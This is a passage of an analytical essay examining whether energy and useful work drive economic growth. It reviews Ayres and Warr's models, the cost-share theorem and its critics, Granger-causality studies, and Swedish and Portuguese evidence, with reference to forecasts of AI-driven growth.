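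Warr and Ayres (2012), in *Useful work and information as drivers of economic growth*, followed up the explanation based on computers. They split the capital stock into information technology and everything else, which raised the number of parameters from two to three. They report that the new function explains US growth accurately, including the years after 1975, and they also applied it to Japan. But they already knew where the old model fell short when they added the new input. Information technology grew rapidly in those years, and any other input that did so might have closed the gap too. Growth after 2012 would be a better test of the model.

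### Replacing labour with exergy

A decade later, Ayres, Savin and colleagues (2022), in *Exergy versus labour in aggregate production functions*, tried leaving labour out altogether. They used data from 1960 to 2014 for Australia, Canada, China, France, Germany, India, Italy, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States, which together produced more than 65 percent of world output. One version of their ordinary Cobb-Douglas function used conventional capital and labour, with labour measured by payments to employees. The other used exergy and capital measured in energy units.

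Exergy performed just as well as labour, in individual countries and in all ten together. In INSEAD Knowledge's *The Costs of Fuelling Economic Growth*, Ayres added that the version with labour, unlike the version with exergy, needed a multiplier for technical progress to match output. He concluded that exergy was the "only 'factor of production' that counts".

The study does not support so strong a claim. When Ayres and colleagues included capital, labour and exergy together, all three had positive and statistically significant effects in the pooled data. In the separate country results, exergy was significant and labour was not in China and Japan, while the reverse was true in the United States and the United Kingdom. When two inputs grow along similar paths, one can replace the other in a formula, and the fit then cannot show which of them raised output.

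The study is also hard to reconcile with the earlier US work. It apparently used exergy without converting it to useful work, although raw exergy had failed badly to explain US growth from 1900 to 1998. The shorter period and different measure of capital may explain why the results differ. If so, the result depends on the measure of capital as well as the measure of energy.

### What the model implied about future growth

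In 2005, Ayres and Warr expected capital, labour and useful work to keep explaining growth quite well for some time, with a small but increasing contribution from information technology. To forecast growth this way, they needed to project useful work. *REXS* (Warr and Ayres, 2006) does this by modelling two kinds of learning. An economy uses less exergy per unit of output as it accumulates output, and its conversion efficiency rises as it accumulates experience in producing useful work. These two kinds of learning replace the constant rate of technical progress in standard forecasts.

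In their 2009 book, Ayres and Warr used a version of this model to project US output to 2050. Each year's output affects the next year's capital and energy use, so small differences build up. They ran three scenarios with different rates of improvement in conversion efficiency.

| Scenario | Average growth in conversion efficiency per year | Average growth in output per year |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.40% | −1.29% |
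| Middle | 0.72% | 0.38% |
| High | 1.18% | 2.20% |

Ayres and Warr thought US growth would most probably stop between 2030 and 2040. They argued that power stations and engines had become harder to improve, and that an economy dominated by services had fewer jobs left for machines to take over. They thought the high scenario was technically possible but unlikely without drastic policies to promote heat pumps, battery-powered cars, rooftop solar panels and other efficient technology.

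In the forecast, a difference of less than 0.8 percentage points in annual efficiency growth determines whether the economy shrinks or grows at about its present pace. Few people could predict conversion efficiency that precisely over half a century, so the date when growth stops is much less reliable than the general warning that slower efficiency gains could reduce growth.

Growth has not stopped so far, and 2030 is still more than three years away, but the middle scenario already looks too pessimistic. Its growth rates range from −1.89 to 1.75 percent a year, whereas Moll and Imas put current growth at about 2 percent, and the Bureau of Labor Statistics found that US private nonfarm output grew by 2.6 percent in 2025. Growth of 2 percent is closer to the high scenario. It would fit the model if US conversion efficiency has risen by about 1.2 percent a year, but not if efficiency has risen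 much more slowly. For the world as a whole, the estimates of Brockway and colleagues imply that efficiency rose by only about 0.6 percent a year between 1971 and 2020.

Two of the book's other expectations have held up badly. Ayres and Warr wrote that world oil output might already have peaked or would do so within about a year, yet the IEA found demand for all fuels still growing in 2025. They also expected information technology to remain marginal in the economy, but three years later they needed it to make their model fit. Ayres and other co-authors were more cautious in a 2013 paper, whose abstract appears in P2P Foundation's *Contribution of Energy to Economic Growth*. They wrote that continued growth on the historical trend "cannot safely be assumed", because energy matters much more to production than its small cost share may indicate.

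## Comparing energy's estimated importance with its share of costs

Ayres and Warr's fits imply that useful work has an output elasticity of roughly 0.4 to 0.5 in the United States, up to ten times what energy's share of costs would suggest. Most economists take this as a sign that the fits are flawed, since correct fits would mean that firms everywhere are passing up enormous profits.

### Why the two should be equal

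Take a firm that sells its product for one dollar a unit and buys an amount of energy E at price p. One more unit of energy raises output by ∂Y/∂E, which economists call the marginal product of energy. The firm buys energy until the last unit brings in just what it costs, so

∂Y/∂E = p

Multiplying both sides by E/Y gives

(∂Y/∂E) × (E/Y) = pE/Y

The left side is energy's output elasticity and the right side is its cost share. The same steps work for capital and labour.

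*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026), which applies the same reasoning to research, gives a more general proof. It assumes only that firms produce their chosen output at the lowest cost. Each input's price is then proportional to its marginal product, and with constant returns to scale, the cost shares equal the elasticities. Even if firms make mistakes, the shares reflect what they believe about marginal products.

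Suppose a firm with sales of 100 dollars spends 5 on energy, 70 on labour and 25 on capital, and that the true output elasticities are 0.5 for energy and 0.1 for labour. Buying 1 percent more energy would cost 5 cents and add 50 cents to sales. Dismissing 1 percent of the staff would save 70 cents and reduce sales by 10 cents. Anyone who believes energy's elasticity is this high has to explain why managers don't keep buying energy and cutting staff until neither raises profit.

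### What energy costs

Final customers in the United States spent the equivalent of 6.7 percent of GDP on fuel and electricity in 2022, according to the US Energy Information Administration's (EIA) *U.S. energy spending increased by more than 20% in 2022* (2024). The EIA's *Inflation-adjusted U.S. energy spending increased by 25% in 2021* (2023) puts the share at 5.6 percent in 2021, the third-lowest since 1970, and 4.8 percent in 2020. Spending fell in 2023 but was still above its long-term average, the EIA found. The share is higher in states that produce a lot of oil, gas or coal, such as Alaska (13.2 percent) and Louisiana (11.1 percent), according to the EIA's *Total energy price and expenditure estimates* for 2023.

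These figures include petrol and heating that households buy, so they overstate energy's share of production costs. *Directed technical change as a response to natural-resource scarcity* (Hassler, Krusell and Olovsson, 2019) uses a narrower measure, the value of fossil fuels relative to US output. That ratio was about 3 percent in 1949 and has swung widely since, with no obvious long-run trend.

Like Ayres and Warr, Kümmel and Lindenberger (2014) found a gap between cost shares and fitted elasticities. In *How energy conversion drives economic growth far from the equilibrium*, they fitted the LINEX function to data from three countries, using energy rather than useful work.

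| Economy and period | Capital | Labour | Energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Germany (West Germany until 1990), 1960–2000 | 0.38 | 0.15 | 0.47 |
| German industry, 1960–1999 | 0.37 | 0.11 | 0.52 |
| Japanese industry, 1965–1992 | 0.18 | 0.09 | 0.73 |
| United States, 1960–1996 | 0.51 | 0.14 | 0.35 |
| Typical cost shares | 0.25 | 0.70 | 0.05 |

The estimates are rough. For the United States and for Japanese industry, the margin of error on labour's elasticity is as large as the elasticity itself. But energy's elasticity is far above 0.05 in every row, even after allowing for the stated errors.

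### Supply chains, unpaid nature and the cost of engines

Ayres and Warr object that the usual proof assumes an economy that makes one product in one step. Real goods pass through many firms, and Ayres and Warr argue that each later stage multiplies energy's contribution.

A simple supply chain doesn't support this. Suppose a steelworks spends 5 dollars on energy and 15 dollars on labour and capital, and sells its steel for 20 dollars. A carmaker buys the steel, spends another 80 dollars on labour and capital, and sells its cars for 100 dollars. One percent more energy gives 0.25 percent more steel, because energy is a quarter of the steelworks' costs. That gives 0.05 percent more cars, because steel is a fifth of the carmaker's costs. The overall elasticity is 0.05, which equals energy's share of the final price.

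The stages would multiply energy's effect if firms charged more than their costs. A firm with a markup of 20 percent stops buying energy while the last unit still brings in 20 percent more than it costs. With three such firms in a row, the elasticity would be 1.2³ × 0.05, or about 0.09. For it to reach 0.5, all three would have to charge more than twice their costs. Markups probably explain part of the tenfold gap, but not all of it.

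Ayres and Warr also point out that the national accounts record payments to people but none to nature for things like coal. But a firm decides how much coal to burn based on the price per tonne, regardless of who receives the money. The argument applies better to things that firms don't buy at all, such as a stable climate, which can be vital to production and still have a cost share of zero. If firms don't pay for the damage that burning fuel does, fuel is too cheap for them and they buy more of it, which lowers its marginal product (the output added by the last tonne).

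Beaudreau (2025), in *The Solow Residual or What Happens When Moral Philosophers Try Their Hand*, takes the more extreme position that only energy is physically productive, because neither workers nor tools are a source of force. This confuses two meanings of "productive", supplying force and raising output. An elasticity measures how output changes when an input changes, wherever the force comes from. For example, an extra inspector who catches faulty parts increases what a factory can sell without its machines using more power.

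A more promising reply is that useful work costs more than fuel. To get motion out of petrol, people also have to buy an engine. The EIA's figures include the cost of power stations, through the price of electricity, but not the cost of cars, furnaces and factory motors. If a third of all capital spending went on such equipment, the typical shares in the table would put useful work at about 13 percent of costs rather than 5. That narrows the gap a lot while keeping the cost-share theorem, but it can't close it. Even if all capital spending went on such equipment, the share would be only 30 percent, excluding the wages of the people who run it. The equipment would also have to be subtracted from the capital stock.

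### Limits on what firms can combine

Kümmel and Lindenberger dispute the theorem itself. The standard proof assumes a firm can choose any combination of capital, labour and energy, but real firms face technical limits. Machines can't run above full capacity, however much electricity the owner buys, and firms can only automate as far as existing technology allows.

When Kümmel and Lindenberger add these limits to the firm's problem, the elasticity of input i becomes

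Xᵢ(pᵢ + sᵢ) / [sum of Xⱼ(pⱼ + sⱼ) over all inputs]

where X is the amount of an input, p its price and s a "generalized shadow price", which expresses the effect of the limits in money. If the limits don't matter, every s is zero and the formula gives the cost share. They got the same kind of result when they assumed that society maximizes welfare over time instead of firms maximizing profit.

Assuming capital's shadow price is zero, the formula yields the German elasticities in the table only if shadow prices make energy worth about six times its market price to firms and labour about a seventh of its wage. On this account, firms want to replace workers with cheap energy but don't yet have the machines to do it.

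This is a gap in the standard proof, and it fits the long shift from labour to powered machines. But it shows only that elasticities can differ from cost shares. Kümmel and Lindenberger acknowledge that their formula can't calculate the elasticities, because the shadow prices depend on them. Their estimates still come from the LINEX fit, so they are subject to its problems.

An elasticity is also somewhat hard to interpret at such a limit. If a factory's machines already run at full capacity, 1 percent more electricity adds nothing to output, while 1 percent less may cut it by 1 percent. Kümmel and Lindenberger reply that firms usually stay somewhat below the limit, because demand fluctuates and because union agreements or severance pay can discourage automation. But if a factory is running below capacity because it lacks customers, using more electricity won't increase its sales.

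Limits of this kind are entirely believable over a few years, but to explain the gap they would have had to stay tight for four decades. Firms replace most of their machines in that time, and a sixfold difference between what energy is worth and what it costs should have drawn many inventors to look for ways around the limits.

### Small changes and large ones

The cost-share argument can be right about the effect of one more unit of energy and still be a very poor guide to what happens when a lot of energy is lost. Baqaee (2025), in *How Microeconomic Disruptions Affect the Macroeconomy*, explains the difference with a result that Charles Hulten published in 1978. In a perfectly competitive economy, if oil producers become 1 percent less efficient, total output falls by 1 percent times the ratio of oil sales to GDP. This holds however complicated the supply chains are, because the sales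 figure already reflects them.

Hulten's theorem holds for small changes, but a large disruption changes the sales share itself. Oil sales rose from 2 percent of world GDP in 1972 to almost 8 percent in 1980, so by the end of the decade a further disruption of a given size reduced output by almost four times as much. If a disruption made oil producers 10 percent less efficient, output would fall by 0.2 percent at a constant share of 2 percent, but by about 0.5 percent if the share climbed steadily to 8 percent during the disruption.

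Baqaee and Farhi (2019), in *The Macroeconomic Impact of Microeconomic Shocks*, worked out how to calculate such effects in general. The damage grows faster than the disruption when an input is hard to replace, when its producers can't easily expand, and when industries throughout the economy use it. They found that accounting for this almost tripled the estimated effect of the 1970s oil shocks on world output.

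That partly answers one of Kümmel and Lindenberger's best arguments. They note that energy use fell by up to 7 percent in the crisis of 1973–75, which at a cost share of 5 percent should have lowered output by only 0.35 percent. Actual losses were up to ten times larger. Tripling the predicted loss gives about 1 percent, without assuming that energy has a high elasticity in normal times. Much of the lost output is still unexplained, although energy need not have caused all of it.

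Conversely, when energy is plentiful, its share of costs falls and each addition raises output by less. Today's low share is therefore consistent both with energy having been essential to industrialization and with 10 percent more energy adding rather little to output today.

The large-change case is the relevant one for forecasts of AI-driven growth. If AI multiplied every other input and energy supply barely moved, energy would become relatively scarce, much as if its supply had been cut. Its current 5 or 6 percent share of costs would then be a poor guide to its importance. Baqaee and Farhi find a slow version of this in US history. Industries with slow productivity growth took up a rising share of spending, which lowered total productivity growth between 1948 and 2014 by 20 percentage points.

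### How innovation saves energy

The harm from an energy shortage depends on how easily people can do without energy. Hassler and colleagues found that this depends on how long people have to adjust. They fitted a production function to US data, with fossil fuel as one input and a combination of capital and labour as the other.

From one year to the next, they found almost no substitution between the two. The evidence is that fuel's share of output follows its price very closely. If people had halved their fuel use whenever the price doubled, the share would have stayed the same. Instead, it rose nearly as much as the price did.

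In the short run, an economy uses fuel in nearly fixed proportion to capital and labour, so output can grow faster than fuel use only if technology gets better at saving fuel. Hassler and colleagues therefore inferred the level of fuel-saving technology from prices and quantities. It hardly improved for decades, then began improving rapidly right after the oil shocks of the 1970s, while improvement in technology that saves capital and labour slowed. They conclude that research effort is limited and shifts toward saving whichever inputs have become expensive.

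In the model, research shifts toward saving energy as energy becomes more expensive, until energy's share of costs stabilises. The long-run trade-off between progress in saving energy and progress in saving capital and labour equals the ratio of the inputs' cost shares. If energy's share is 7 percent, giving up 0.1 percentage points of annual progress in saving capital and labour yields about 1.3 points of progress in saving energy. The working paper's point estimate for the long-run share is around 7 percent (its abstract gives "a little below 10%"), with consumption growing by about 1.9 percent a year. If research could not respond and energy-saving progress stayed too slow, the share would approach 100 percent.

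The journal version, *Directed Technical Change as a Response to Natural Resource Scarcity* (2021), also has very low substitution in the short run and much more in the long run. A global model in *Finite Resources and the World Economy* (2021) likewise produces fairly stable cost shares.

"Fuel-saving technology" is a broad category here that includes a shift from making steel to selling insurance. It also includes replacing an oil-fired power station with a nuclear one, because the data leave out nuclear and hydroelectric power. Studies of particular industries suggest somewhat less flexibility than Hassler and colleagues find for the economy as a whole.

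The bigger problem for AI forecasts is speed. The US response to the oil shocks took place in an economy growing by a few percent a year. If output grew by 16.6 percent a year and energy supply by 1.7 percent, output per unit of energy would have to rise by almost 15 percent a year. The American record contains no evidence that this is possible. AI might speed up energy-saving research too, but the forecast would have to include that effect.

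Naudé (2026), in *To Infinity and Beyond!*, rejects this line of work, calling directed innovation a "magical trick" that relies on inputs being easy to substitute. That criticism only partly applies to Hassler and colleagues, who start from almost no substitution and estimate the rest from data. But their long-run result does require that output per unit of fuel can keep rising forever, which economists have debated since the 1970s.

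### Can capital replace a finite resource?

In 1972 *The Limits to Growth*, a report based on computer simulations, warned that growth could end in collapse as resources ran out and pollution built up. Robert Solow and Joseph Stiglitz disagreed, and in 1974 they published models of an economy that depends on a limited stock of a resource such as oil. *Natural resources in the theory of production* (Couix, 2019) traces the dispute that followed.

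Solow asked whether a constant population could keep up a constant level of consumption forever. He used a Cobb-Douglas function:

Q = Kᵃ × Rᵇ × Lᶜ

Here Q is output, R is the amount of the resource used each year, and a, b and c are elasticities that sum to one. To keep output steady while using less of the resource, people need more capital. With labour constant, rearranging the formula gives

R = constant × K^(−a/b)

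If people invest the same amount every year and machines never wear out, capital grows in a straight line and resource use in year t falls in proportion to t^(−a/b). Total resource use over all future years is finite only if a/b is greater than 1. Solow's condition is therefore that capital must have a higher elasticity than the resource.

The condition depends on the very elasticities that Kümmel and Lindenberger dispute. With typical cost shares, a is 0.25 and b is 0.05, and the economy meets the condition easily. With their fitted elasticities, the United States meets it, but Germany and Japanese industry do not. The cost-share values also have the rather surprising implication that doubling the capital stock would allow the same output with one thirty-second of the resource, because a/b is 5.

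Stiglitz's model allows for population growth and technical progress. Consumption per head can hold steady if the rate of technical progress is more than b times the rate of population growth. If the population grows by 1 percent a year, technology has to improve by just over 0.05 percent a year when b is 0.05, and by just over 0.5 percent when b is 0.5.

Partha Dasgupta and Geoffrey Heal published a third model in the same journal issue. They used a utilitarian standard, which weighs the welfare of all generations, instead of requiring constant consumption. Hassler and colleagues built on their analysis for the case where the resource is hard to replace.

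Whether a finite resource limits growth depends heavily on how easily other inputs can replace it. If the elasticity of substitution is above one, people can in principle produce without the resource. If it is exactly one, as in the Cobb-Douglas function, Solow's condition applies. If it is below one, each unit of the resource can support only so much output, and a finite stock can't support constant consumption forever unless technology keeps improving. Solow and Stiglitz cited estimates above one by William Nordhaus and James Tobin. Stiglitz admitted that the figure might fall as resources became scarcer, and past data can't rule that out. Hassler and colleagues, by contrast, estimated a short-run elasticity near zero for fossil fuel.

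In *Comments on the Papers by Daly and Stiglitz* (1979), Nicholas Georgescu-Roegen called Solow's result a "conjuring trick". He objected that the resource could shrink towards nothing in the model as capital grew, even though building capital uses up resources too. Couix points out that Solow's model already includes this, because capital comes out of output and output requires the resource. Georgescu-Roegen's better argument was that workers and machines turn materials into products and can reduce waste, but can't create the material they work on.

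Georgescu-Roegen's former student Herman Daly renewed this criticism of Solow in 1997. Daly wrote that, by Solow's logic, a cook could make a cake "a thousand times bigger with no extra ingredients" just by stirring faster and using a larger bowl.

Stiglitz (1997), in *Georgescu-Roegen versus Solow/Stiglitz*, replied that economists measure output by the value of its services, not its weight. His examples were a drinks can that needed far less aluminium than it had a few years earlier, and a calculator weighing a few ounces that did the work of machines weighing many pounds. He added that the models were meant for the next 50 to 60 years, and that nobody took their infinite horizon seriously. Solow had earlier described exponential population growth as unsuitable for the long time scale of his own model, so the two had not always shared this view.

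Ayres also took part in the 1997 debate, and on this point he was closer to Stiglitz than to Daly. He agreed that services have a material basis but denied that there is a limit to how much service a given amount of material can provide.

Couix concludes that neither side proved its case, and that seems right. Thermodynamics sets a minimum amount of exergy for melting a tonne of steel or lifting a tonne of bricks, but it doesn't limit what people will pay for the result, which is what GDP counts. Solow and Stiglitz, however, never showed that value per unit of energy can rise without limit. They chose a formula in which it can, partly because the formula was easy to solve. *Climbing the Energy Ladder* (Lemoine, 2025) still uses a Cobb-Douglas function for final output, with energy as an input. In such a function, energy's share of costs stays the same however scarce energy becomes, so it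 can't represent the kind of shortage that Baqaee and Farhi describe.

For a forecast about the next 15 years, how fast people can build new energy supply matters more than running out of a finite stock, since much of the new supply could come from sunlight. Over longer periods, waste heat puts a physical limit on rapid growth in energy use. Naudé cites a calculation that energy use growing by 2.3 percent a year would produce enough waste heat to boil the earth's surface in 400 years, even if all the energy were renewable. At 16.6 percent a year, the same increase would take about 59 years, which is within Stiglitz's "intermediate run".

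### The cost share as a warning sign

If energy starts to hold back growth, its cost share should rise. When supply can't keep up with demand, the price goes up, and buyers spend more of their income on energy because they can't cut their use much in the short run. Baqaee recommends watching changes in sales shares because the forces that raise spending on a scarce input also make its scarcity harmful.

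The US figures don't show a sustained rise so far. Energy's share rose from 4.8 to 6.7 percent between 2020 and 2022, but it started from a pandemic low, and the EIA attributes much of the 2022 increase to high oil prices after Russia invaded Ukraine. A share that rose for years without a war or an embargo to explain it would be much stronger evidence.

The test can miss a shortage because regulators often set electricity prices, so a utility may put new customers on a waiting list instead of charging more. A factory or data centre that never gets connected adds nothing to energy spending. Kümmel and Lindenberger would object more fundamentally that prices don't measure what energy is worth. But even on their account, a shortage severe enough to make buyers outbid each other should raise energy's share of costs, whatever its starting level.

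Energy's share of costs also gives a rough estimate of how much an energy shortage slows economic growth. If energy supply grows 10 percentage points a year more slowly than other inputs, annual economic growth falls by about half a point when energy's share is 5 percent, and by 3 points when it is 30 percent. Someone who forecasts very fast economic growth with slow growth in energy supply should therefore be able to say how high they expect the share to rise.

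## Testing whether more useful work causes more output

Ayres and Warr's function follows US output closely until the 1970s, but output and useful work both rose for most of the century, and any two rising series tend to look related. Suppose two people toss coins in separate rooms, and each adds 3 points to a running total for heads and 1 point for tails. Both totals rise by about 2 points per toss, so after a hundred tosses the correlation between them is close to 1, although neither affects the other. The function also has adjustable parameters, which make a close fit even easier to get.

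Higher output also raises energy use. Imagine an economy in which people use 1 percent more useful work whenever their incomes rise by 1 percent, but extra useful work does nothing for output. Useful work and output would move in exact proportion, so a researcher who fit output to useful work would estimate an output elasticity of 1 when the true value is zero. Real economies differ from this one, but richer households do buy bigger homes and drive more, so some of the correlation between useful work and output surely arises this way.

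### Cointegration and Granger causality

The prices of petrol and crude oil both drift over the years, but the gap between them never stays very large for long. Economists call such series cointegrated. To test for cointegration, they fit a long-run relation between the series and check whether the errors keep returning to zero. If the errors drift away, the fit may be as meaningless as the one between the coin tossers' totals. Finding cointegration makes a coincidence less likely, but it doesn't show which series drives the other, or whether something else drives both.

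For direction, researchers mostly use a test that Clive Granger introduced in 1969. Useful work "Granger-causes" output if past useful work helps to predict output better than past output does alone. A simple version for cointegrated series is

Δyₜ = c + aΔyₜ₋₁ + bΔuₜ₋₁ + λ(yₜ₋₁ − βuₜ₋₁) + error

where y and u are the logarithms of output and useful work, Δ is the change from the year before, and the bracket measures how far the two were from their long-run relation last year. If b is reliably different from zero, useful work helps to predict output in the short run. If λ is reliably negative, output moves back towards the long-run relation after a deviation, which researchers call long-run causality. They then put Δu on the left and test the opposite direction in the same way.

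This is a test of prediction, and one thing can predict another without causing it. A steelworks that expects large orders fires up its furnaces before it sells any steel, so its energy use rises before its output does, although the expected orders caused both. Goff warns against inferring real causation from the test without a known mechanism. The test can also miss real effects. If a power shortage closes factories within weeks, last year's energy use may not help much in predicting this year's output.

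### Tests on the United States

In an influential 1993 test, David Stern compared total energy use, measured by heat content, with an index that weights each fuel's growth by its share of energy costs. If electricity makes up 60 percent of energy costs but only 20 percent of heat content, and its use grows by 5 percent while coal use stays flat, the index rises by 3 percent and the simple total by 1 percent. Stern argued that researchers can show energy Granger-causes US output only if they use the index, which adjusts for energy quality, and include capital and labour. Bruns, Konig and Stern (2018) replicated the study and stress the quality adjustment and the inclusion of capital, and to a lesser extent labour.

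Useful work also adjusts energy for quality, but unlike Stern's index, it counts improvements in engines and furnaces. Warr and Ayres (2006), in *Economic growth, technological progress and energy use in the US*, looked for a stable long-run relation between useful work and US output from 1900 to 2000. Their preferred Cobb-Douglas function has elasticities of 0.71 for useful work, 0.28 for capital and 0.01 for labour.

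That function doesn't pass the tests very well. Warr and Ayres write that the Durbin-Watson statistic, which measures whether errors persist from year to year, was close to its ideal value of 2 for almost all their functions, but the values in their table lie between 0.09 and 0.23. The preferred function has 0.17, which means that about nine tenths of each year's error carries over into the next. They also couldn't rule out that its errors drift without limit, so they hadn't established cointegration. They found signs of a structural break in the errors, which can make this kind of test fail even when a relation exists. A break may explain the failure, but it would also mean that the relation changed during the century.

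Warr and Ayres (2010), in *Evidence of causality between the quantity and quality of energy consumption*, used a shorter period, 1946 to 2000. With capital and labour included, they got the result they had hoped for, that both exergy and useful work Granger-caused GDP. The effect of exergy appeared in both the short and the long run, but the effect of useful work appeared only in the long run. They found no evidence of causality from GDP to either measure, and concluded that long-term growth requires either more energy or more efficient use of it.

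This is the most direct evidence for Ayres and Warr's position, but there are reasons to doubt it. The test has only 55 annual observations for each of its four variables. It also found that half a century of rising American incomes had no effect on energy use, which is hard to believe and suggests that the test missed real effects. The different results for exergy and useful work are odd too. Warr and Ayres note in the 2006 paper that the two series have very similar short-term ups and downs, because conversion efficiency changes slowly. A method that finds a short-run effect for one and not for the other is probably rather sensitive to small changes in the data.

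### Combining hundreds of tests

Researchers have run several hundred studies of this kind on energy and GDP, and Brockway and colleagues report that the studies reach no consistent conclusion. Bruns, Gross and Stern asked whether the many significant results reflect a real effect in *Is there really Granger Causality between Energy Use and Output?* (2014). They collected more than 500 papers and selected 72 that were good enough and similar enough to compare. These contained 574 pairs of tests, with each pair testing both directions of causality between energy use and output.

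Their method relies on sample size. If energy really affects output, four times as much data should roughly double the test statistic. If there is no effect and journals prefer significant results, more data won't strengthen the results. Bruns and colleagues found almost no correlation between sample size and the test results in either direction of causation.

Bruns and colleagues traced much of the excess of significant results to overfitting. Researchers have to choose how many past years (lags) to include in the equation. Those with short data series tended to include more lags, and equations with too many lags for their data produce false positives. After correcting for this, Bruns and colleagues still found no genuine effect in the literature as a whole, in either direction.

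Bruns and colleagues found a robust effect of output on energy use in studies that included energy prices. The theory of demand predicts this, since people buy more energy when they are richer and less when it is expensive. The result isn't evidence that energy has no effect on output, though. If cheap energy raises output by encouraging people to use more of it, holding the price fixed removes the changes that would reveal the effect. Studies that included employment showed signs that energy affects output, but only where the series had first passed a test for cointegration. The evidence for this effect weakened when studies included capital. They suggest this could be because machines and energy are hard to substitute for each other, so the two rise together and their effects are hard to separate.

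The analysis is therefore good evidence that most published tests are unreliable, but it provides little evidence about useful work. Only one of the 72 studies adjusted energy for quality, so Bruns and colleagues couldn't test whether the adjustment matters. They also list errors in measuring energy among the possible reasons for missing a real effect.

Later studies haven't settled the matter. Goff describes a 2022 study by Tran and colleagues of 26 mostly rich countries from 1971 to 2014. It found that energy use Granger-caused GDP below a GDP of 48,170 dollars per person, while GDP Granger-caused energy use above that level. Another, by Alola and colleagues, found that GDP drove non-renewable energy use in 16 European Union countries between 1997 and 2014, and not the reverse. *The Impact of Electricity on Economic Development* (Stern, 2017), a blog post about a review Stern wrote with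 Paul Burke and Stephan Bruns, reports few methodologically strong studies of electricity's effect on whole economies. The best one they found measured the combined effect of several kinds of infrastructure, so it couldn't isolate the effect of electricity.

A threshold like the one Tran and colleagues found would make sense if extra energy helps most where people have little of it. But the exact figure deserves little confidence because it comes from the kind of test that Bruns and colleagues found fragile.

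### Two centuries of Swedish growth

*The Role of Energy in the Industrial Revolution and Modern Economic Growth* (Stern and Kander, 2011) uses Sweden's unusually long records to examine how energy could have been crucial to industrialization and yet look unimportant now. The energy Swedes used, including firewood, food and animal feed, was worth about 90 percent of GDP in 1800 but just over 10 percent by 2000. A Cobb-Douglas function can't reproduce this decline, because it keeps every input's cost share constant.

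Stern and Kander therefore combined capital and labour in a Cobb-Douglas function, then combined the result with energy in a function whose elasticity of substitution they estimated from the data at between 0.64 and 0.69. With an elasticity below one, energy severely limits growth when it is scarce but hardly limits it when it is abundant.

They then simulated Swedish growth with some of its causes switched off:

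| What stops changing after 1800 | GDP per person in 2000, as a share of its actual level |
|---|---|
| Quantity of energy | 42% |
| Quality of energy (the mix of fuels) | 79% |
| Technology that gets more output from energy | 24% |
| Technology that gets more output from labour | 28% |

If the quantity, quality and productivity of energy are all held fixed, GDP per person falls to a third of its 1800 level. Technology that raised the productivity of labour contributed little to growth before 1900 but became its main source after 1950. Stern and Kander think this is why modern growth theory, which relies mostly on data from after 1950, could work well without including energy.

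The simulation shows how much energy mattered if the model is right, but it doesn't test whether energy caused growth. In the model, growth doesn't affect energy supply, whereas in reality a richer Sweden could afford to import more coal and build more dams. Stern and Kander acknowledge that the scenarios are unrealistic for this reason. Their estimates also imply that technology made labour less productive before 1900, which they admit seems to make no sense, though it might reflect how they modelled capital. The exact percentages may be unreliable too, because the simulated figures rise 33-fold over the two centuries, while the paper puts the actual rise in GDP per person at 17-fold.

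In contrast, Jakob Madsen and colleagues found that changes in British coal production had no significant effect on the growth of labour productivity between 1700 and 1915, once they allowed for innovation. Stern and Kander reply that people needed inventions to use more coal, so coal could have been essential even if the regression attributes the growth to innovation. They add that a regression on yearly changes only picks up immediate effects. Both points are fair, but they also show how hard it is to separate the effects of energy and technology, even with two centuries of data.

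### Portugal and the choice of model

In *Does a small cost share reflect a negligible role for energy* (2016), Santos, Domingos and colleagues tried to reconcile useful work with the cost-share theorem. They used Portuguese data from 1960 to 2009 and accepted a production function only if its variables were cointegrated, no elasticity was negative, and the inputs Granger-caused output in the long run. Seven of the ten models they tried met all three conditions.

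In their best model, useful work affects output through capital. A machine adds to output only when it runs, and running it uses energy, so they used useful work and labour to estimate how much of the capital stock was in use. They then put this estimate into an ordinary Cobb-Douglas function with labour. The elasticities were 0.31 for capital and 0.69 for labour, almost exactly the average shares of Portuguese income that went to each. The residual was about 1 percent of growth, compared with more than 60 percent in one of the models with only capital and labour.

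This idea is attractive because firms pay for machines and energy together, but the good fit depends on replacing the recorded capital series with one calculated from useful work, which on its own already follows Portuguese GDP very closely. The errors are several times larger when the same function uses recorded capital. If capital in use rises by 1 percent with each percent of useful work, the model still gives useful work an elasticity of 0.31, well above energy's share of costs. Santos and colleagues suggest that payments for useful work are counted as part of the payments to capital. That is plausible for the cost of engines and furnaces, but much of a country's capital is buildings, roads and software.

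*From Theory to Econometrics to Energy Policy*, by Heun, Santos and colleagues, gives two examples of how choices made before fitting can also change the conclusion. The first is the order in which a function combines its inputs. The results favoured heavy investment in energy only when capital and labour were combined first and energy was added afterwards, which is the order Stern and Kander use for Sweden. The second is whether the inputs are adjusted for quality. With unadjusted inputs, the results favoured investing about equally in labour and energy, whereas with adjusted inputs they favoured labour.

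The people who developed the Portuguese explanation still use it. In the slides *A importancia da energia no modelo economico*, Domingos et al. (2025) explain Portugal's Solow residual by energy-corrected capital. They rely on the 2018 version of the study, whose data also end in 2009. A much better test would be to keep the estimated function unchanged and see how well it predicts the years since 2009, which include a deep recession, a pandemic and an energy crisis.

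### Is useful work the residual under another name?

Useful work includes conversion efficiency, which is a form of technology. Critics can therefore object that Ayres and Warr removed technical progress from the residual by counting it as an input. The algebra supports them. If B is exergy, η is conversion efficiency and useful work has an elasticity of c, a Cobb-Douglas function becomes

Y = A × Kᵃ × Lᵇ × (Bη)ᶜ = (A × ηᶜ) × Kᵃ × Lᵇ × Bᶜ

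Efficiency ends up next to A, the multiplier that normally stands for technology. Warr and Ayres accept this, and in the 2006 paper they call useful work "effectively a surrogate" for technological progress.

Their defence is that efficiency can be measured, whereas Solow's residual is only a remainder, so no observation could contradict it. An engineer can measure a power station's efficiency without knowing anything about GDP, and if efficiency stagnated while the residual kept growing, that would be evidence against the theory. This is roughly what happened in the United States after the 1970s. Brockway and colleagues add that economists already treat labour this way. Counting a better-educated workforce as a larger input also moves growth out of the residual, and few people object.

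The defence works only in part, because the theory depends on an elasticity as well as on measured efficiency. Brockway and colleagues estimate that world conversion efficiency rose by about 0.6 percent a year between 1971 and 2020. This explains 0.3 percentage points of annual growth if the elasticity is 0.5, but only 0.03 points if it is 0.05. Engineers can measure the efficiency gain, but the elasticity is still estimated by fitting GDP, with the problems that involves.

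Researchers could test the idea more strictly by entering exergy and efficiency as separate inputs and checking whether their elasticities match. If useful work drives output, 1 percent more fuel and 1 percent better conversion should raise output equally, because each delivers 1 percent more useful work. If efficiency had a much larger effect than fuel, it would probably be a proxy for technical progress in general, such as better materials, better-trained engineers and better-run factories.

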